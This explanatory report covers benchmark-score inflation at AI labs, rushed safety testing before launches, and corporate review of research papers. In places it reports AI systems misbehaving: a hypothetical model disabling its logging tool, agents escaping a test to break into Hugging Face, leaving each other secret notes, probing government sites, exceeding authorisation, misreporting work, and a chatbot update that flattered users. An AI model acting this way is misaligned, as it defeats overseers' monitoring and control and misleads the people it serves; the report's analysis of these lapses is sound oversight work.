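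Heron's developer also chooses which comparisons with rival models to publish. If Heron and another model are equally good across 20 benchmarks, luck alone will put Heron ahead on about ten of them, and the developer can publish a chart of only those ten. It could also compare Heron with the rival's previous model, or use scores that the rival got with a smaller computing budget.

Training towards the test is harder to classify because it does change the model. Training Heron on questions like those in a benchmark will improve its score, but may not make it better at anything else.

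### Best-of-N selection

Testing several versions of a model and announcing only the best score is called best-of-N selection. The best score will be too high on average, even if the researchers record every score honestly, because the top version usually owes its place partly to luck.

If Heron has 27 versions, all with a true score of 1,200, each measured score will differ from 1,200 by a random error because a test has only so many questions or voters. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one version has a 97.72% chance of scoring below 1,220. The chance that all 27 do so is 97.72% raised to the 27th power, or about 54%. Nearly half the time, the lab can therefore announce a score of 1,220 or more for a model whose true score is 1,200.

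More generally, if Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that the highest of N errors is below x is Φ(x) to the power N. The average of that distribution, m(N), gives the expected overstatement:

overstatement = σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error.

| Versions tested (N) | m(N) | Expected overstatement if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
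| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

The first few extra versions inflate the score the most. Going from one version to five adds almost 12 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. An easy set of questions therefore raises all their scores together, leaving smaller differences for the lab to choose between. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement shrinks to σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N). For 27 versions, that is about 14 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 6 points at 0.9.

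Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation among five closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the two tests. In their examples, 27 related versions increase the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent versions would.

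They also checked 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to be statistically convincing even if the lab had tested only one version. Ordinary noise is therefore a more immediate concern than hidden selection when comparing neighbours on that leaderboard.

The result also changes if the versions differ in ability. Suppose their true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ. The winner's measured score will then be about m(N) × √(σ² + τ²) above the average version's true score. A fraction τ² / (σ² + τ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. With 27 versions and σ = 10, the numbers are:

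| Spread in true ability (τ) | Winner's measured lead | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the versions differ a lot in quality, testing many of them and picking the top scorer mostly finds a better model, although the winning score still overstates how good that model is. A lab can remove the effect of luck by retesting the winner on fresh questions. Any lead that reflects real quality will remain, but customers benefit from it only if the lab releases that version.

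### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which started as an academic project, type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry statistical model to convert these votes into scores on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. A user would hardly notice this difference, but it can decide which model comes first. Willison (2025) remarked in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

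*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests themselves from January to March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private models from Meta just before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision.

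Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They used a simulation to estimate the possible gain, but the paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's numbers depended on a spread that its designers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the estimated gain is proportional to the spread.

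An experiment on the real site is more convincing. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between those.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. It was, but noise alone is enough for best-of-N selection to inflate the reported score. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 10 points if they are the usual 95% intervals.

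The operators estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under the simple formula above, this implies a σ of about 5, so testing 27 versions would have gained Meta about 10 points by luck rather than 20. The operators added that the boost fades to nothing as new visitors vote on the released model. However, a lab announces its rank at launch, before most of those votes come in.

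The operators also denied favouring large labs. They said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping a lab find its best model was good. The last argument is reasonable if the versions really differ. The critics also had an interest in the dispute, since many of them worked for Cohere, which makes competing models. The paper discloses this, and the operators pointed out that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

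Labs also receive many of the questions that visitors ask their models, which makes it easier to train for the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

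| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena-style questions but no better at general knowledge. The operators replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed questions, so it can't show what would happen on the live site. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the Arena's rankings, but that might change once labs train for one of them. The experiment shows that this kind of training can work, but it doesn't show that any lab did it.

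### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. One of its models, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had entered it under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it entered in the Arena. In fine print, Meta described the Arena entry as an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

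Two days after the release, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. The Decoder (2025) reported that they published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

Luck would explain a drop of perhaps 10 or 20 points, but a fall from second place to below the previous year's models suggests that the versions were different and that the public couldn't download the higher-scoring one.

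Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the Llama 4 version in question was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the correct name. Meta also denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version, as Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, attributed others' failure to reproduce Meta's results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

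In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun disagreed with Meta's direction and was leaving to start his own company, so he may have had reasons to be harsh. Meta's fine print supports his claim about the Arena entry, but his own statement is most of the evidence for his claim about other benchmarks, which he didn't name.

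Meta's attempt to look good also backfired. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes LeCun as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". It is unclear from the quotation whether Zuckerberg objected more to the selective scores or to a model that critics were calling a flop. Employees at other labs could draw different lessons depending on which it was.

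### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that usually take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch revealed at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

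Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions, except for those to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set when it wrote the explanation, so the set had not been available to check the December score.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had also prevented Epoch from revealing that OpenAI had access to the problems, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it didn't do so systematically. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed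 verbally not to train on the problems.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch ran its own test of the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April.

Several innocent factors could explain the gap. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that the model got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, notes that OpenAI also published a lower figure that month, which matched Epoch's result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, or that the results may differ because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

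OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the public o3 was also a different model from the December preview, with less computing power available and extra training for chat and other products. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% or 88% on an older puzzle benchmark, depending on the computing budget, while the public version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of that benchmark's dataset but had not directly trained the public model on it.

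No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath's answers. If it had, the released model would probably have scored well above 10%, although this is weak reassurance about the preview, which nobody outside OpenAI could test on those problems. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI presented a score that needed exceptional computing power beside a 2.0% that rivals had achieved without it. Chen mentioned aloud that the 25% score depended on aggressive settings, but the number is easier to remember than the condition.

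A smaller model, o3-mini, showed the same kind of gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it scored 32% in OpenAI's set-up and 11% in Epoch's, and argues that people who can't see the problems have little idea what a given score means.

Epoch has since changed its practice. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a score of 2% on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. In November 2025, Epoch had also raised the limit on how much text models could process per problem tenfold, because newer models kept reaching it. A lab that compares an old FrontierMath score with a new one could therefore credit its model with improvements that came partly from changes to the test.

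### Scores that changed during a launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew the announcement and republished it later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini, a Fortune journalist, compared archived copies of the page.

| Measure | First version | After republication | A day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
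| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on those problems stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable briefly doubled. But other changes favoured competitors. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. OpenAI said that it had withdrawn the page for an unrelated reason and had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. It added that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. OpenAI soon reversed the change that had favoured Astra most, which is at least as consistent with a hurried correction as with a plan to mislead.

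A draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page listed 99.99%. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with OpenAI's features switched on. Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum level and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI probably switched from reporting the score at maximum effort to reporting the best score at any level, a form of best-of-N selection. The published page disclosed that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The change raised the score by just over a percentage point, but the gain could be much larger on a noisier test.

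Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that labs can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that higher scores help their marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which readers need to calculate how much of a difference might be noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because the model and its settings are often still changing days before a launch. He wanted labs to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

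### Rules for reporting scores

Benchmark operators have tightened their rules since Llama 4. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a lab that wants an early listing for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the lab releases a different one, Arena removes the model. Scores from private testing are preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a provider choose the instructions its public model received before each conversation, but the newer version no longer mentions this.

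These rules would probably have caught the Llama 4 switch, and the fresh votes help correct scores that were high by luck. But labs are still allowed to test multiple versions in private and withdraw the ones that do badly. The Arena has not adopted either of Singh and colleagues' proposals, which were to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each provider to perhaps three versions at a time.

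The ARC Prize Foundation is stricter in some ways. Since November 2025 it has recognised only scores from its own tests on hidden tasks as verified, because it had found that other scores were confusing the market. It uses a single run for each result and tells labs not to treat its tests as a development tool. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors, who include AI labs, can't delay or edit them. After Astra, it decided to report results from the standard harness and the lab's preferred harness separately. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, but its Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so the limit evidently has exceptions.

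A leaderboard operator's rules apply only to the tests the operator runs. Labs themselves run many of the tests they report in announcements, and at OpenAI separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. Leaderboard operators cannot find out how many versions, prompts or settings those teams tried first.

Yang and Chen suggest that outsiders who don't know how many versions a lab tested can calculate how many it could have tested before its lead stopped being convincing. One third-place model on the Open LLM Leaderboard would lose its statistical support if its developer had made as few as three tries, while a stronger result on a newer version of the leaderboard held up under every adjustment they showed. The method requires an assumption about how similar the hidden versions were, and only the lab has the data to check that assumption.

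## How launch dates shorten safety testing

A lab can't finish testing a model until it has finished training it, so safety testing comes near the end of the schedule. The launch date may depend on something else, such as a rival's announcement, a conference or a funding round. If training overruns and the date doesn't move, the testers have less time.

Suppose Heron's lab sets aside 30 days for testing, but training ends three weeks late and leaves only nine. Heron switches off the logging tool in one session out of every 2,000, and the testers can read 100 sessions a day. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n sessions is:

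1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n

This comes to 78% for 30 days of testing and 36% for nine. The lab can make up some of the difference by running more sessions at once and having another model read the transcripts. People are harder to speed up when they have to make sense of a strange transcript, invent an unplanned test, or check that a fix worked.

A fixed date also shifts the burden of proof when the results are unclear. Without one, the lab can keep testing until the people who want to launch can show that Heron is safe. Once the company has booked a stage and briefed journalists, anyone who wants to wait has to show that Heron is dangerous, and the shorter test gives them less evidence.

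A lab that delays a launch can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued that companies struggle to make credible safety commitments or verify each other's, which encourages them to cut corners (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

### Nine days for GPT-4o

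OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the launch, OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. One of these people said that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish them. The teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed launches for them despite objections from commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

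The Washington Post reported in an investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted, that testing lasted one week. The two figures may cover different work, since the Post was describing the tests for catastrophic risks under OpenAI's new preparedness framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests began.

An unnamed member of the preparedness team defended the process to the Post. He had realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule was "squeezed" and the company was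 rethinking its approach.

The fallback plan is good evidence that OpenAI took the possibility of a bad result seriously. But it protected the launch date as well as the public, because OpenAI would have had something to present on 13 May whatever the tests found. The plan also applied only if the results were alarming, not if the testing was unfinished. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, the team had not entirely completed or verified its testing by the launch, although it had preliminarily judged the model safe.

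OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. It told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That second statement is hard to reconcile with its employee's account of fitting the tests into the time available.

The argument over GPT-4o's risks continued after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* rates the model's risk from persuasion as borderline medium. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher later told coworkers that the risk might be high. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high rating. It replied that a flaw in the later tests had caused the higher ratings, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

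OpenAI may be right about the flaw, but outsiders can't check. Its point about safe use is weaker, because people are unlikely to report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. When a result is this close to a threshold, a few more weeks of testing can determine which side it falls on. The following April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and stopped assessing it before release, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

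The clearest allegation about investors concerns o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024 while trying to raise as much as $7 billion. A source told Fortune that Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as training ended, largely to prove to potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought the model wasn't ready, but Altman overruled them, and staff were still refining it weeks after the launch.

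Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation. OpenAI had also labelled the public version a preview, warning customers that it was unfinished. The claim about Altman's motive appears to come from one anonymous person, whereas several people described GPT-4o's rushed testing.

### The update that flattered its users

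In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened in unusual detail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds information from The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Neither account mentions a rival's launch or a conference. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not plan an announcement. The case shows that the burden of proof can fall on those who want to delay a launch even when there is no deadline.

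OpenAI trains a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, engineers added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when they tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

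Engineers produced many versions and narrowed them to a handful. The version they chose, known internally as HH, went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores |
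| A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers' "vibe check" | How the model felt in long hands-on use | Slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

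The accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the problem. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That discussion may never have reached the people who made the decision, but if it did, OpenAI's account understates the warning.

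OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That framing made it almost certain that the testers would be overruled. The same evidence would have seemed a stronger reason to hold the update back if someone had asked whether to give hundreds of millions of people a chatbot that the company's own experts found odd.

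The A/B test was also less independent of training than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-ups in the test. If people reward flattery, flattery will improve both the training score and the test result. Testing HH on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust these results over the vibe checks.

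OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust them. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and the company needed growth to justify its valuation. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches this figure because people return to a product that is useful. That is often true, but people also return to a product that flatters them, and the figure includes both kinds of return.

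OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had again given more weight to measurable improvements than to a fault that was harder to measure.

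The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't be attributed to HH, because it was the default for only a few days, and journalists can't establish how many of the people would have become ill anyway. The cases still show why it matters whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations even for small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

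GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less validating and better at recognising users in distress. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Staff who wanted to delay a popular update would therefore still have to argue against a growth target, though the target doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

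### Warnings about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

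Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster, and said it had slowed some development. In the remarks that the newspaper published, he did not dispute the exchange with the two employees. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in the article.)

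The employees wrote the emails before anyone knew about the break-in, and the reporters saw them, so the emails are good evidence that executives had received a specific warning. If the newspaper's account of the reply is accurate, the emails also show that the executives gave the release date as a reason to go ahead. But the article paraphrases that reply, so readers can't tell whether the executives rejected more monitoring or meant to add it later.

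OpenAI has since confirmed part of what the employees said. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools.

The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. The models got out through a software vulnerability, which monitoring would not have closed, although it might have alerted somebody sooner. OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the agents had been leaving one another secret notes for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But another agent reached the internet in September, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, and a review then found earlier undetected cases.

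Employees of a large lab probably send executives many warnings, and journalists are much more likely to hear about the ones that came true. To judge whether the executives were reckless, an outsider would need to know what the employees proposed, how long it would have taken, and how many similar requests the company had accepted.

### When labs held back

Labs do sometimes delay, restrict or cancel their work for the sake of safety, and most of the recent examples followed public embarrassment.

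| Decision | Already public | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays a freely downloadable model, July 2025 | No comparable scandal | A later launch, while a Chinese rival released its own |
| Anthropic restricts the first release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | The July 2026 break-ins had not happened | Sales to customers without access |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Research delays, plus about 20% more computing for the work it monitors |
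| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, summer 2026 | Incidents involving its own models | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training, late September to 1 October 2026 | Hugging Face and other incidents | About a week of training and one abandoned model |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | The same incidents, and the pause | A planned October release |

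The timing of the slowdown doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, because an incident gives a lab new information about danger as well as bad publicity. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards it announced in August were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though in its own statement it named the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed in its framework, before the scandal, to pausing development at that level, so it had a reason to slow down other than bad publicity.

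That pause was also partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold, but it continued smaller training runs and product work. The company reported "great cost and delays" without giving a total, and said it would not bill customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. Astra still went to its first customers on 3 September, less than a month after OpenAI identified the possible critical risk.

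By then both companies were preparing to list on the stock market, and caution had become good for their image. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Pauses may also help keep staff. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of its researchers would have followed without a pause.

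Anthropic's statements were harder to follow. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that came to light in late July. It hasn't given exact dates, but the pause may well have been under way when it made the first statement. In April, before those incidents, Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work, when they could have been building products to sell.

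On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet, which the company's safety case had assumed was impossible. OpenAI discovered this itself, stopped the run and later that month paused other work with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the public learned of the pause hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on US government websites. This timing makes it impossible to tell how far embarrassment influenced the decision to pause.

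While training was paused, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI cut off internet access when training resumed. Those connections had remained after OpenAI tightened its controls following the Hugging Face incident, so a company under pressure to resume training could easily have left them in place.

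GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a lab putting safety concerns ahead of a launch date. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), and it was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help. The company confirmed that it had cancelled the release the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been most useful to show. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's view that major AI companies rarely cancel a release over safety.

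In AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI had promised to treat such behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch. OpenAI's own tests found the faults, so it could probably have released the model without outsiders knowing the results. But after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, it had more reason than usual to fear what would happen if customers discovered them.

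Cancelling the release only deprived OpenAI of an upgrade, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. That model wasn't obviously safe either. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than two of its predecessors. OpenAI evidently found it easier to withhold a new model than to withdraw one that people were already paying for.

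The two decisions that came before the 2026 incidents have a different explanation, which is whether OpenAI could undo the release. When Altman postponed the downloadable model in July 2025, he said that OpenAI needed more safety tests because it could never recall the model once people had copies, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. Safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer, the head of the project wanted a model the company could be proud of in every respect, and the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong competitor, Kimi K2, on the day of the announcement. But Altman's argument makes sense, and the same reasoning applies to the sycophancy update. OpenAI could undo that update in about a day, which made it tempting to launch first and see what happened.

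Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, and OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got Astra first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Restricting a release gives defenders time but reduces the lab's sales. It also lets the lab present the model as too powerful for immediate general release, which may impress investors more than an ordinary launch. A lab can therefore keep its launch date, announce its headline result and still give testers more time before general release.

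## How communications, legal and policy staff review research

Researchers at AI labs usually need the company's permission to publish. Publication review gives staff responsible for the lab's reputation a say over its scientific papers as well as its announcements. Labs rarely release reviewers' comments, so most of what outsiders know about the process comes from leaked messages and former employees.

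### What reviewers can ask for

Suppose two of Heron's researchers write a paper on their finding that Heron switches off the logging tool in one of every 2,000 sessions. They blame a training method that the lab still uses. They submit the draft for internal review and name the conference they are aiming for. A senior scientist checks the experiments. Lawyers look for trade secrets and for sentences that somebody could read out in court. Policy staff think about how officials will react, and communications staff think about the headline. Any of them can ask for changes.

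| Request | What happens to the Heron paper | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | "Dangerous" becomes "unexpected" | The fault, but not how much it worried the researchers |
| Cut | The authors remove the figure of one in 2,000 | That the fault exists, but not how common it is |
| Delay | The paper comes out six months after the launch | Everything, but after many customers have chosen a model |
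| Block | The authors file the draft away | Nothing |

If a company's review removes the most worrying number from a paper, readers can't tell from the paper that anything is missing. Conference referees can't correct the omission, because they see only the version the company approved.

Review can make a paper very bland even if none of the reviewers wants to hide anything. A lawyer who misses a careless admission may have to explain it to her boss after a lawsuit, but nobody will thank her for leaving the paper's strongest sentence intact. The blandness can build up when several cautious people each ask for one small change.

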